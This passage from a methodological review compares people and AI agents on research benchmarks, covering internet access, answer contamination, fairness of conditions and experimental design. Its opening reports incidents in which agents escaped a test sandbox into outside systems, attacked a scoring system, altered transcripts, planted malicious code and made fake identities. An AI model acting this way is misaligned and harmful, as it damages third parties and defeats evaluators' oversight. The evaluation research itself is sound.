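In AISI's study, a configuration error made one model's task impossible. The model tried to reach AISI's own evaluation systems by running code on an outside internet service, and the attempt set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage or leaked information, but says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

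Two more serious cases became public in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed their safety settings for the test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) quotes the head of Anthropic's frontier red team, who told his staff to remember it as "the first true AI safety incident".

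According to Angulo and colleagues, OpenAI first said that the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that the attack was aimed at the scoring system. If the investigators are right, the break-in is closer to grader gaming than to solution contamination. They also found that the transcripts had been altered, so the evaluators could not have relied on transcripts alone to learn what happened.

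The other case involved AISI, whose *Incident Report* explains that the institute gives agents open internet access and disables some safety filters to find out what the agents can do. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that agents using two models took 19 malicious actions in 10 of 122 runs. For example, they tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to contact people.

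According to Out-Law, a legal news service, the agents had not been told explicitly what they were forbidden to do on the internet. The security expert Bruce Schneier read the published instructions and thought the agents had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), he compares the agents to a genie. AISI could not determine whether the agents knew they were dealing with the real world.

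AISI ended the tests it was running. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that AISI is also tightening internet controls, introducing real-time monitoring and redesigning its evaluations. The article says Anthropic had also disclosed unintended actions by its agents during security tests.

A closed connection would have prevented the AISI case, where internet access was part of the design. In the OpenAI case, the agents had no permission to leave the test environment, but the barrier failed. Both tests asked agents to hack and switched off some of the usual safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent would cause harm while speeding up a program or replicating a paper. Still, the cases are a reason to restrict what any agent can send, even when evaluators want it to read freely.

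### Remedies and the reading they cost

A remedy can protect the score by keeping the answer from the agent, or protect outsiders by limiting what the agent can do. Most remedies do one better than the other, and most also block some material that a researcher would normally read.

| Remedy | What it blocks | What can still go wrong | Legitimate reading lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to search for solutions | Most searches for the answer | Disobedience; answers found by accident; outside harm | Little, if the wording is narrow |
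| Blocked sites | Known pages with answers | Copies on other sites; outside harm | Other useful pages on the same sites |
| Approved sites only | The rest of the web | Answers on the approved sites; misuse of any that accept posts | Sources that nobody thought to approve |
| Package mirror | Everything except software packages | Newer packages that contain the answer | Papers, forums and online manuals |
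| Frozen copy of the web | Later pages; contact with live sites | Answers online before the copy was made | Recent documentation; interactive services |
| Unpublished tasks | Ready-made answers | Outside harm; later leaks of the task | None |

Blocking sites works best when the answer exists in a few known places, such as the code repository for a published paper, and works badly for popular question sets, which are copied all over the web. Han and colleagues recommend several layers of filters for this reason. Blocking a whole site can also make a research task harder than intended. For example, Hugging Face hosts leaked answers, but also the models and datasets that many machine learning experiments need.

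An approved list prevents more leaks but requires the evaluator to predict what a good researcher would read. CAISI reviewed its agents' internet use and found that they mostly installed software. On security tasks they also consulted documentation, short reference sheets and FactorDB, a database of factored numbers that is useful in cryptography. It therefore decided to run coding tests fully offline, and security tests with access to package installation and a short list of approved sites.

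A list built from past use will be biased towards what earlier agents read. If they rarely opened papers, the list may leave out papers that a later agent would have used well. CAISI plans to keep monitoring the sites its agents try to reach, which should catch some of these omissions.

A package mirror is a local store of software that an agent can install without reaching the rest of the internet. It meets the most common need CAISI observed and restricts the agent little on tasks where it mainly needs to run code. The mirror must hold versions from the right date, because o3 found fixes on SWE-bench Verified by installing newer ones. Packages contain source code and often some documentation, so an agent can still read about the tools it installs.

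A frozen copy of the web would let the agent read widely without sending anything to real people or systems. Han and colleagues tried a rough version of this, a date filter that hid pages published after the benchmark but left the agent on a live connection. The filter also relied on the dates that websites supply and could miss pages without one. For tasks that use new software, a late copy may contain answers, while an early one would leave out the newest documentation, which helps a model most.

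If a benchmark uses unpublished tasks, agents can read anything on the web without finding a ready-made answer, so legitimate reading need not be restricted. Kirgis and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both chose their research questions with this in mind. The protection ends when the answer appears online. Han and colleagues add that published search logs can spread a benchmark's questions.

For comparisons with people on research tasks, unpublished tasks and a frozen copy of the web would work well together. The agent could read nearly everything a person could, but it couldn't find the answers or harm anyone outside the test. This combination would also be the most expensive, since experts would have to write new tasks regularly and somebody would have to build the copy. A cheaper arrangement for existing tasks is a package mirror, a few approved reference sites and a narrowly worded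 instruction, with a review of the transcripts to catch problems the restrictions don't prevent.

### Whether people face the same temptation and checks

The people who set the original human standard often had no answer to find online. Competitors in the events behind Cybench could not read walkthroughs published after the competition, and the engineer who first fixed a SWE-bench bug could not look up the fix. An agent attempting the same task years later could find these answers, and so could people hired to attempt it today.

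Human participants can also have a financial reason to use a solution they find online. Under METR's bonus scheme for HCAST, for example, a walkthrough that replaced hours of work would have been worth money. A person risks losing the job and their reputation if caught, which may make them more careful than an agent. But someone can also find a solution accidentally, by searching for an error message and opening a page that explains the whole task.

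No comparable rate exists for people. CAISI, Kouremetis and colleagues and AISI could search every command in their agents' transcripts. METR's HCAST recordings are the nearest equivalent for people, but Kwa and colleagues did not say how many attempts they excluded for cheating. The lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that people follow the rules more closely than agents do.

Applying the same check to the HCAST recordings would be possible but would take more judgement. When CAISI was developing its tool, it found it useful to start with reviewers that flagged any internet search. That is practical for agents that seldom search. People look things up throughout a task, so the same approach would flag nearly every recording, and a reviewer would have to decide whether each page explained a technique or gave away the answer.

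## Should both sides face identical conditions?

The same rule can affect people and agents differently. A ban on web searches barely affects an agent that rarely searches but greatly hinders a person who searches all day. Researchers who compare the two have given four main answers to what a fair comparison should hold equal. Both sides could work under conditions that are identical, that differ in form but serve the same function, that let each side perform at its best, or that match how each would work in an ordinary job.

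Suppose a task asks for a program that uses a software library released last month. The person has never used the library and reads its manual before starting. The agent's model has never seen the library either, because its training ended before the library existed.

### Identical conditions

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* states most plainly that everything from the instructions to the external tools should be the same for people and AI systems. METR's shared environment for HCAST comes close to that standard.

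The main advantage of identical conditions is that they leave researchers few choices to make. If both sides have the same files, tools and time, a difference in scores can't come from a difference in any of those. Researchers can set the rules without a theory of how people or models think, and an outsider can check whether the researchers followed them. Researchers who adjust the conditions separately for each side might unintentionally keep adjusting until they get the result they expected.

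However, formally identical conditions can still affect people and agents differently. In its March 2024 guidelines for evaluators, METR treats several such differences as bugs to fix. A website may detect automated visitors and block the agent while letting people in. A task may depend on clock time in a way that causes trouble only for the agent. People may also unknowingly rely on information that the agent cannot reach.

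It is also hard to say which tools are external. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing a whole AI system with its built-in tools, partly because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. The paper concedes this is a bit like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. If web search is built into the system, the agent could keep it in a test that bans external tools, while the person would have nothing comparable.

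Researchers also have to decide which people should take part, even when both sides face identical conditions. The DeepMind paper proposes a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, whereas METR hired experienced professionals. Most adults in a representative sample can't program, so they would fail the library task no matter what they could look up.

In the library case, this position allows either both sides or neither to have the manual. If neither had it, both would have to guess function names, and their scores would be a poor measure of engineering ability. Giving it to both is unusually fair because neither side starts with any knowledge of the library. An agent that never opens the manual gets a low score, but that score still counts because the result measures how well each side does the task in this environment, including whether it decides to read.

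### Different conditions with the same function

Psychologists who study infants and animals rarely use identical conditions. To study how rewards affect learning, they may give water to rats, stickers to children and money to adults, because each group values different rewards. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers who compare people with machines should likewise adapt the conditions to each.

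His argument depends on the distinction between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does on a particular occasion). Infants, for example, seem to know that unsupported objects fall. In psychologists' experiments, they stare longer at an object that appears to float than at one resting on a surface. They still drop their toys because they can't control their hands well.

Firestone suggests three ways to stop such limits from distorting a comparison. Researchers can give the machine a human limit, give people a machine's limit, or choose a different version of the task for each. In one study that gave people a machine's limit, they looked at patterns of visual noise that an image-recognition network had labelled as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When people had to choose from the network's list of labels, they agreed with it more often than chance. Part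 of the apparent difference between people and the network had come from the network's limited choice of answers.

A study of grammar shows how unequal preparation can produce a misleading result. Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on sentences with nested clauses, where a verb has to agree with a noun much earlier in the sentence. People did better, but they had received instructions, training and feedback on the task, while the models got the sentences with no preparation.

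Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe how Lampinen repeated the comparison with a few examples in the models' prompts as a substitute for the training people had received. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. Lampinen tested models from 2023 or earlier, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns of the same unevenness when people get practice trials and models get none.

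The weak point of this approach is that someone has to judge whether two kinds of help are equivalent, since Lampinen's examples were not identical to the people's training. A researcher could keep adding help until the model succeeds and then call all of it preparation. Under a test offered by Millière and Rathkopf, a demand is incidental if it lowers the score and is conceptually separate from the ability under study. For example, models often do better on grammar when researchers compare the probabilities they assign to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when researchers ask them which sentence is better. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, argue that a score reflects both a model's knowledge and its ability to handle the test's format.

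The test doesn't settle every dispute. Models matched or beat average people at letter-pattern puzzles but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting, which the models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. The model should have the tool if counting is incidental, but if counting is part of the reasoning that the puzzle measures, the tool does some of that reasoning for the model.

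The manual raises the same difficulty. Ashik and colleagues found that supplying documentation affected results more than the model's size or family did. Matching by function would let a researcher paste the manual into the agent's prompt, perhaps as the usage examples that helped most in the tests by Liu and colleagues. The score would then measure whether the model can use a new library once it has the information, but the researcher would have noticed for it that the information was needed, which is arguably part of an engineer's job.

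People's mistakes need the same scrutiny as agents' mistakes. The philosopher Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated idea of human competence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that this bias threatens comparisons between people and neural networks, and *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions whether researchers should excuse people's errors as slips but not a model's. A person who skims the manual and passes the wrong parameter has still made an error. A researcher who dismisses that error as carelessness should also ask whether an agent's wrong parameter was a lapse.

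Even when conditions are matched by function, a failure can still reflect a real difference in ability. Firestone describes a project that taught sign language to a chimpanzee to test whether chimpanzees fail to speak only because of their vocal tract. The chimpanzee learned some words but never the grammar, which made it more likely that the difference was real. Similarly, if an agent has a library's manual and examples in its prompt and still can't use the library, lack of access is no longer a plausible explanation.

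### Each side at its best

METR's guidelines support the model's side of this position, calling for a score that represents everything the model could do with a plausible amount of further improvement, such as fine-tuning (extra training for a specific purpose) or a better scaffold. METR's reasons concern safety. Someone could steal a model and modify it, and the users of a public model will try many more prompts than an evaluator can. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the evaluator's tasks while keeping its abilities.

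Evaluators should therefore use the best available scaffold, ideally with advanced browsing tools. They should correct what METR calls spurious failures, even during the final test. A failure is spurious if an easy fix would work on any task, as when an agent wrongly claims that it can't use the internet. Evaluators should try to reduce failures without an obvious fix beforehand, on a separate set of practice tasks, but count any that appear in the final test. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and described its recommendations as informed guesses.

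When an agent fails because it guessed instead of looking something up, the failure falls between real and spurious. METR classes it as a tradeoff because a simple correction can make the agent look up things it already knows. The evaluator may correct the guessing during the final test, or work on it with the practice tasks and then let later failures stand. If the agent lacks a fact that only one task requires, METR counts that as a real failure.

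In the library case, an evaluator could therefore give the agent a better browser or train it to consult documentation, but could not add the new function names to its prompt. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) suggests that a better system could help considerably. The system it describes retrieves current documentation and checks the model's code for library errors. It produced more correct code with every model tested, including GPT-5, and greatly reduced the use of libraries that don't exist. Fine-tuning alone would probably help less, because Liu and colleagues found that its benefits carried over to unfamiliar functions mainly when the model also received information about them.

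The person at their best would be a strong programmer with good pay, enough time to read the manual and a reason to care about the result. The comparison then estimates how the most capable version of the agent would do against a capable, motivated expert.

Evaluators tend to put more effort into the agent's side of the comparison. METR acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, an online post that calculates time horizons by its own method, finds that the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 falls to 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's baseliners on the longest tasks. The estimated date at which AI reaches human level moves much less, from early to late 2026.

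METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. The people who run a human baseline could make the same declaration about pay, recruitment and working time, though many would find it hard to do so truthfully.

### Each side as it works in practice

A company deciding whether to use an agent needs to know how the agent compares with its current staff, who can search the web, ask colleagues and use AI tools. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which proposes tests for engineering workflows, recommends measuring a human-led workflow, an AI-assisted one and two kinds of agent separately. Each should keep its normal software, and researchers should not switch off useful features in the older workflows to make the new one look better.

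It also wants researchers to count software licences and the hours that people spend reviewing an agent's work as costs.

It is also becoming harder to recruit people willing to work without AI. METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI tools speed up software developers, but concluded that its new data was unreliable. More developers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR thinks this probably makes the measured speedup too small. The developers who gain the most from AI are presumably the least willing to give it up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part.

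*Cyborg evals* quotes METR's finding that 30% to 50% of the developers who took part had chosen not to submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The post concludes that researchers can't compare human performance on software tasks in 2026 with that in 2024. It proposes using people with AI as the reference group, and comparing those who have current models with those who have the next generation.

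Task length is another problem. To prove that a task is possible without AI, somebody has to finish it without AI, which becomes impractical once tasks take weeks.

*AppSci-Bench* is one of two recent studies that compare agents with people who could use AI. Two people attempted each task with a coding assistant, and the agent scored below the better of them on most tasks. This is weaker evidence for the people than it sounds, because the agent would score below the better person two times out of three even if all three attempts were equally good on average and varied only by chance. The agent did no better than either person on three of the tasks, but the paper concludes that neither side is consistently ahead.

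*AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a data science competition about collaboration between people and AI. GPT-4o, prompted directly, finished near the middle of the 29 teams. An agent built on Claude Code did much better in every field but still finished well below the top teams. The best of 29 teams is a demanding standard, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how a typical data scientist compares with a current agent.

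The main objection to such a reference group is that it changes whenever the tools do. If an agent and its human rivals both switch to a better model and both scores rise by ten points, the gap between them stays the same, and a reader who sees only the gap would miss the progress. The comparison also can't show what people could do without the tools, which matters if the tools fail or if people are supposed to check the agent's work.

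Under this position, a person working with the new library can read the manual and use a coding assistant, while the agent gets whatever access the company would normally allow. The assistant may well run on the same model as the agent, in which case it also lacks information about the library. The person's advantage would then come from realising this and giving the assistant the manual. If the two sides tie, the person has not measurably improved the score.

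### What a model already remembers

The objection to identical access that is hardest to answer is that cutting off the internet for both sides puts the person at a greater disadvantage. A model absorbs a compressed and imperfect record of much of the web during training and keeps that record when disconnected, while the person has nothing comparable to fall back on.

Suppose a task requires 20 facts about a popular library, and a person can recall 12 of them while a model can reproduce 19. With internet access, either could find the rest. Without it, the person lacks eight facts and the model lacks one. So when evaluators take both sides offline to keep the agent from finding the answers, they also change the comparison, usually in the agent's favour.

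People bring years of training too. Experienced engineers aren't expected to forget what they learned at university, and it would be odd to penalise a model for having learned more. People also know things that no model has read, such as a maintainer's memory of earlier bugs. If the question is what each side can do from its own resources, both should be allowed to use what they remember.

This reply is right that memory is part of ability, but it treats knowing methods and remembering exact wording as the same skill. Professionals learn which methods exist, when to use them and where to find the details. They leave much of the exact wording to manuals because they have always had manuals to consult. That is probably why METR's baseliners spent so much time on reminders. A closed test takes away the details that people sensibly chose not to memorise, so a bad result may be caused by a forgotten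 command rather than poor engineering.

The reply is also weak when a model has seen the solution in training, because a person's education rarely includes the worked answer to the test. Starace and colleagues note that the original code for almost all the papers in PaperBench is online, so models could absorb it in training and get inflated scores. They thought this unlikely for the models of early 2025, because the papers were recent, but expected it might become a problem later.

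Memorisation is difficult to prove. METR advises evaluators not to exclude a task merely because the model did unusually well on it. Better evidence would be long verbatim passages from a known solution, or a high score from an agent that does not seem to understand the problem. A program that works on the first attempt is also suspicious if the task normally takes several rounds of debugging.

Giving both sides internet access lets the person look up facts they don't know, but the comparison is still unequal because looking them up takes working time.

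Firestone's suggestion of giving machines human limits is difficult to apply here, because evaluators can't make a trained model forget the web. But they can choose tasks that its training doesn't cover, such as using a library released last month. Neither side remembers any of that library's functions, so the objection hardly applies. The model's memory may even be a handicap if it recalls outdated functions, as it sometimes did in the tests by Ashik and colleagues. However, a benchmark of only new libraries would leave out an advantage that models have in ordinary work, where most tools are years old.

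### Which question each comparison answers

The choice of conditions can decide who wins. Suppose the agent scores 0.70 on the library task with the manual in its prompt and 0.15 without it. Under identical conditions the manual is one click away, and the agent opens it in 60% of its runs. Its average score is then

$$0.6 \times 0.70 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.48$$

The other figures in the table are also invented. In the best-case comparison, the agent has a system that always retrieves the manual and checks the code, and it is compared with a well-paid expert. In the everyday comparison, the person has an AI assistant and the agent has its ordinary set-up.

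| Comparison | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identical conditions, manual available to both | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Same function, manual in the agent's prompt | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Each side at its best | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Each side as it works in practice | 0.85 | 0.48 |

All four results could be correct measurements of the same model, and readers often can't tell which one a published score resembles. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and AI.

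A closed test under identical conditions measures how skilled each side is without help, but on familiar tools it rewards recall as much as engineering. Giving both sides the reference material in a form they can use comes closer to measuring the engineering. The library task results show that the model can learn from a manual (0.70) but doesn't reliably do so unprompted (0.48), which is a weakness in a different skill. Identical conditions are still useful for following progress over several years, since the rules can stay the same. METR considers consistency most important in its own choices about human times.

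Whether an agent could replace a worker depends on how each performs in actual working conditions. A company with these results would keep the person, who scores 0.85 with an assistant, unless the agent were cheap enough to justify accepting worse work or paying somebody to correct it. Even *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which calls for identical conditions in its own tests, recommends separate trials in real workflows before deployment.

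A safety threshold depends on what a model could do when skilled people use it, so the relevant figure is the agent's 0.80. An evaluator who reported 0.48 would miss an ability that anyone with a good retrieval system could bring out. The quality of the human baseline matters less for this purpose, because poorly motivated baseliners make the agent look stronger than it is, which might lead a developer to take precautions too early. But a weak baseline would undermine a company's claim, based on the same comparison, that its agent had overtaken expert engineers.

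## Measuring and reporting the effect of access

To measure how much of the gap between people's and agents' scores comes from internet access, researchers have to test both groups with and without a connection. Several recent experiments have done this for agents but not for people, who are much more expensive to test.

### The two-by-two design

The full design has four groups, with researchers randomly assigning each human participant and each agent run to open or closed access. If people chose their own condition, those who felt least sure of the subject might prefer open access, which would make access look less useful than it is. Researchers cannot randomize whether a participant is a person or an agent, so the gap between the two still depends on which experts and which model they selected.

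With invented scores, the results might look like this:

| | Closed | Open | Access effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Agents | 0.45 | 0.48 | +0.03 |
| Gap (agent minus human) | +0.15 | −0.02 | −0.17 |

The agent leads by 0.15 when both sides are closed and trails by 0.02 when both are open. The interaction is the open gap minus the closed gap:

$$(0.48 - 0.50) - (0.45 - 0.30) = -0.02 - 0.15 = -0.17$$

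Subtracting the people's access effect from the agents' gives the same number (0.03 − 0.20). Access helps both groups here, but it helps people by 0.17 more, which is enough to reverse their order.

A study with only one group on each side could also give access to just one of them. An agent without access trails a person with access by 0.05, while an agent with access leads a person without it by 0.18. Unequal access can happen by accident, as it may have on the HCAST tasks that barred agents, but not people, from using the internet.

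An advantage that is the same in both conditions cancels out of the interaction. If a faster GPU raised the agents' score by 0.05 in each condition, each gap would rise by 0.05 and the interaction would still be −0.17. The interaction is therefore easier to trust than either gap alone when the two sides' hardware or pay differs slightly.

The difference between how much people and agents gain from internet access depends on how the benchmark converts results into scores. Suppose that on RE-Bench's kernel task, access lets people cut the running time from 16 seconds to 8, and agents from 4 seconds to 2. Both gain the same amount on the task's logarithmic score, but people save 8 seconds and agents save 2. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results. They should also avoid tasks that one side has nearly mastered, because an agent that scores 0.95 offline on a scale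 that ends at 1 can gain at most 0.05 from access.

### Access offered and access used

The agents' 0.03 is the average effect of offering them access. If they look things up in only 10% of their open runs, the gain in those runs could be much larger. Assume that access matters only through online lookups and that closed runs contain none. The 90% of open runs without a lookup then score the same as they would have offline, so the whole gain comes from the other 10%. If $g$ is the average gain in those runs,

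$$0.03 = 0.10 \times g \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = 0.30$$

Researchers control who is offered access but not who uses it. They can use an instrumental variables estimate to calculate the effect of using access from the effect of offering it.

Comparing open runs that contain lookups with open runs that don't can get the sign of the effect wrong, because agents may look things up mainly when they are struggling. Suppose the runs with lookups average 0.39 and the rest average 0.49, which gives the overall open average of 0.48. Lookups then appear to lower scores by 0.10. But if the runs with lookups would have averaged 0.09 offline, the lookups raised their average by 0.30, and the closed average is still the 0.45 in the table.

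Agents also use the internet to install software, so the assumption that access matters only through lookups often fails. If 0.02 of the 0.03 came from better packages, the gain from lookups would be 0.10 instead of 0.30. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the open and closed groups the same packages.

Participants may also work differently because they know they have access. A person who expects to be able to check syntax later might choose a more ambitious method, even if they never look anything up. Extra time has had this kind of effect even when unused. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours instead of four to design an aircraft. Its score rose by 14.3 points out of 100, although 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours.

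Closed runs may contain lookups too, especially if people have phones. The researchers then have to divide by the difference between the two lookup rates. If people look things up online in 95% of open attempts and 15% of closed ones, their gain of 0.20 becomes

$$\frac{0.20}{0.95 - 0.15} = 0.25$$

for the attempts in which the offer of access led to a lookup. This version also assumes that nobody looks things up only when it is forbidden.

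Dividing the average gain by a small lookup rate magnifies any error in that gain. At a lookup rate of 10%, an error of 0.02 in the average gain becomes an error of 0.20 in the estimated gain from lookups.

### An experiment with agents alone

Cole and colleagues ran the agent half of the design on 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up GPU kernels and forecasting storm surges. Five models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, attempted each task eight times with a web search tool and eight times without. The instructions differed only in a short section on web access. Agents could not download packages, code or data in either condition, so installing software could not explain a difference between them.

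Offering search raised the average score by 0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.011 to 0.018), on a scale where 1 is an estimate of the best attainable result. The agents used the web in only 13% of the runs that offered it, and Cole and colleagues note that they estimated "the effect of offering search, not of using it". Dividing the effect by 0.13 gives a gain of about 0.02 in the runs that searched, with a range from −0.08 to 0.14, so a moderate benefit from searching is still possible.

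In a follow-up on five of the tasks, researchers told Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to research earlier work before writing any code. The agents with web access searched in 79 of 80 runs. A control group received the same instruction but had no web access, so it could use only information learned in training and the files supplied. The estimated difference between the two groups' scores was 0.000, with an interval from −0.035 to 0.035.

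Instructing the agent to search is an efficient way to measure the effect of lookups, because nearly every run contributes data. But it also leads to searches the agent would otherwise have skipped as pointless, so the average gain may be smaller than in runs where the agent chose to search.

The transcripts suggest that search made so little difference partly because the models could often come up with the same ideas offline. In a review of 363 runs that used the web, some of them from other experiments, retrieved material changed the final product in 110 and helped in 72. But of the 180 retrieved ideas that reached a final product, 132 also appeared in the same model's offline runs. In one run, Opus had already planned its kernel when it looked up the exact syntax of an instruction, and nine minutes later it had a faster version. Saving a few minutes may not change the score when the agent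 has hours to spare. Cole and colleagues do not treat the reviewers' judgements about what helped as effects on scores.

The choice of tasks probably also reduced the effect. Cole and colleagues accepted only tasks that would still require substantial engineering after someone adapted public work. A single lookup could matter much more on a task that depends on one function in a new library.

If access has almost no effect on agents' scores on a given benchmark, testing people with and without access is the part of the design most worth funding, because the interaction is then almost exactly the people's access effect with the sign reversed.

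### Setting up the runs

In the open condition, people and agents should have access to the same web. Both could use the same list of approved sites or the same frozen copy of the web, through the same search tool. In *OWE-Bench*, a search returns up to ten results with short extracts, and each run is limited to 50 searches and 100 page requests. Giving people a tool like this would also keep AI Overviews out of their results. The tool might slow them down at first, so they should practise with it before the timed work begins.

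A frozen copy should be tested for leaks of later information. Cole and colleagues tested one by having a model predict the answers to 150 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, after the outcomes were known. With the frozen copy, the model did no better than the market had done at the time. When they only filtered pages by publication date, the model beat the market, because later information had leaked through the filter. The frozen copy still had a small bias, because its search engine ranked papers and packages slightly higher if they became prominent after the cutoff.

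Researchers can add a third level of access, between none and full, to separate the benefit of useful reading from that of leaked answers. *PACE* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a mathematical proof-writing agent under three conditions, with no web access, a frozen web and the full web. On the frozen web, the agent's search tool returned only the titles, abstracts and basic details of papers released before a cutoff date. The 51 tasks asked for proofs of published results, so a search of the full web could find the proof. Any gain from no web to the frozen web would come from earlier literature, while a further gain on the full web could include copied answers.

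People and agents should both connect through a server that logs every page request and its time. Researchers can then calculate lookup rates for both by the same method. The log will not record use of a phone or a printed manual, so closed-book attempts by people also need supervision or screen recordings.

Researchers should record reading time separately from total time, so that anyone who thinks orientation should not count can recalculate the comparison without it. People could mark when they start and stop reading, and researchers could check those times against the server log. For agents, the amount of text read is a better measure than time.

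The effect of access may also depend on the time limit. People who spend their first two hours reading may score lower with access than without it if they have three hours, but much higher if they have eight. Cole and colleagues ran six models at time limits from 1/128 of the full limit up to the full limit. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full one, but trailed by 10 points at the full limit. A comparison between people and agents could reverse in the same way, so researchers should test at least two time limits and tell participants which one they have.

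Evaluators can compare time budgets without a separate run for each one by saving the work in progress during a full-length run. On two *OWE-Bench* tasks, half-length runs ended with about the same score as full-length runs reached at their halfway point. This may not hold for people, who could pace themselves differently if they knew they had a full day.

Repeated runs are necessary because one attempt can go unusually well or badly. Adding tasks may help even more, since scores in *OWE-Bench* varied far more between tasks than between attempts at the same task. Researchers should also interleave the open and closed runs. In the follow-up on searching, the control runs took place two days after the others, so any change in the models' service in between would have affected only one group.

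A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, so repeated human runs require different people, none of whom should have seen the task or its solution. *AppSci-Bench* did not let people attempt tasks they had written, and barred participants from the benchmark's code repository. Agents that search the web need a copy of it saved before the tasks were released. Cole and colleagues require this of anyone who runs their benchmark with search.

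### The cost of human hours

RE-Bench's prices of $855 for a human attempt and $123 for an agent run allow a rough estimate of what the full design would cost. Suppose individual scores in every group have a standard deviation of 0.25, each person makes one attempt, and each condition has $n_H$ people and $n_A$ agent runs. The standard error of the interaction is

$$SE = 0.25\sqrt{\frac{2}{n_H} + \frac{2}{n_A}}$$

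To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.17 at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs a standard error of about 0.061. With equal groups, this would take 68 people and 68 agent runs in each condition and cost about $133,000. Because agent runs are cheaper, 47 people and 123 agent runs in each condition would give the same precision for about $111,000. Neither total includes GPU time.

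The less labor-intensive version needs 752 hours of human work, about 30% of the total in the study by Kwa and colleagues. A large evaluation group could therefore run it if the interaction is this big. Detecting an interaction half this size would require four times as many people and runs.

Detecting the agents' own small gain of 0.03 would take about 1,100 runs in each condition and cost roughly $270,000. If an instruction led agents to look things up in nearly every run, and each run gained 0.30, about a dozen runs in each condition would be enough. The true gain would probably be lower, but giving the instruction is still the better way to find out whether lookups help.

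A pilot with a few people would show whether the assumed standard deviation is realistic and whether anyone can do the task offline. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a format for reporting AI evaluations, includes a pilot and baseline calibration before the main run.

Researchers who can't afford the full design have several cheaper options:

- **Give each person both conditions.** A person attempts one task with access and a different task without it. Differences in ability between people then largely cancel out, so the study needs fewer of them. Researchers have to vary the order and the pairing of tasks, in case people get tired or some tasks are easier.
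- **Leave out closed human attempts.** A benchmark that already has an open human baseline needs only new agent runs, which would give the open gap of −0.02 and the agents' access effect of 0.03. If access never lowers people's scores, the interaction can't be higher than 0.03, but this design can't show how far below that it is.
- **Supply the reading in advance.** Participants work offline with a prepared summary of the literature. Researchers can then tell whether the information itself helps, apart from the skill and time needed to find it.

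*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested the effect of a prepared literature review on teams of five AI agents that looked for ways to correct known faults in a model's behaviour. The agents achieved 23.3% of the possible improvement with full access, 20.7% with neither the internet nor a literature review, and 29.4% with a prepared review but no internet. The paper concludes that losing the internet did not detectably reduce performance once a review was available. Oddly, the agents with a review but no internet did better than those with full access. The review may have saved them time, or the differences may be mostly noise.

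Giving people a prepared review could also save money, because they would spend fewer paid hours searching. But the comparison would no longer measure how well they find sources themselves.

### What reporting standards require

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what AI companies should report when they test a model for dangerous chemical or biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Each item has a minimum requirement and a fuller one:

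| Subject | Minimum | For full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | Number and qualifications | How the researchers recruited them |
| Human results | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, and any important differences from the AI test |
| Human test conditions | Time allowed, and resources such as internet access | Incentives, time actually spent, and any problems |
| Drawing out the model's abilities | Prompting, scaffold, and tools such as web search | Detailed methods and limits on resources |
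| Alternative conditions | Results with different safeguards or tools, or a statement that there was no such test | Summary statistics, or a reason for not testing |

McCaslin and colleagues give sample wording for each item. In their invented example of human test conditions, 15 experts have eight hours and unrestricted internet access, but no AI assistance. The experts earn $200 an hour plus bonuses and spend an average of 7.5 minutes on each question.

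A company that followed the standard would have to disclose whether the people and the models each had internet access, but not how often they used it or how much time they spent reading. These omissions matter more for day-long research tasks than for short questions. McCaslin and colleagues think the standard would be fairly easy to extend to other subjects, including AI self-improvement.

If a company has no human baseline, it should explain why and offer another way to interpret the score. To get full credit, it must support the explanation with details, such as a rough cost estimate if a human test would have been too expensive.

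The checklist by Wei and colleagues covers how researchers design, carry out and report human baselines. McCaslin and colleagues cite it when they recommend calculating the sample size in advance and giving participants enough time, relevant tools and good incentives. They also cite it for the warning that shortening the human test to save money may make the results less comparable with the model's.

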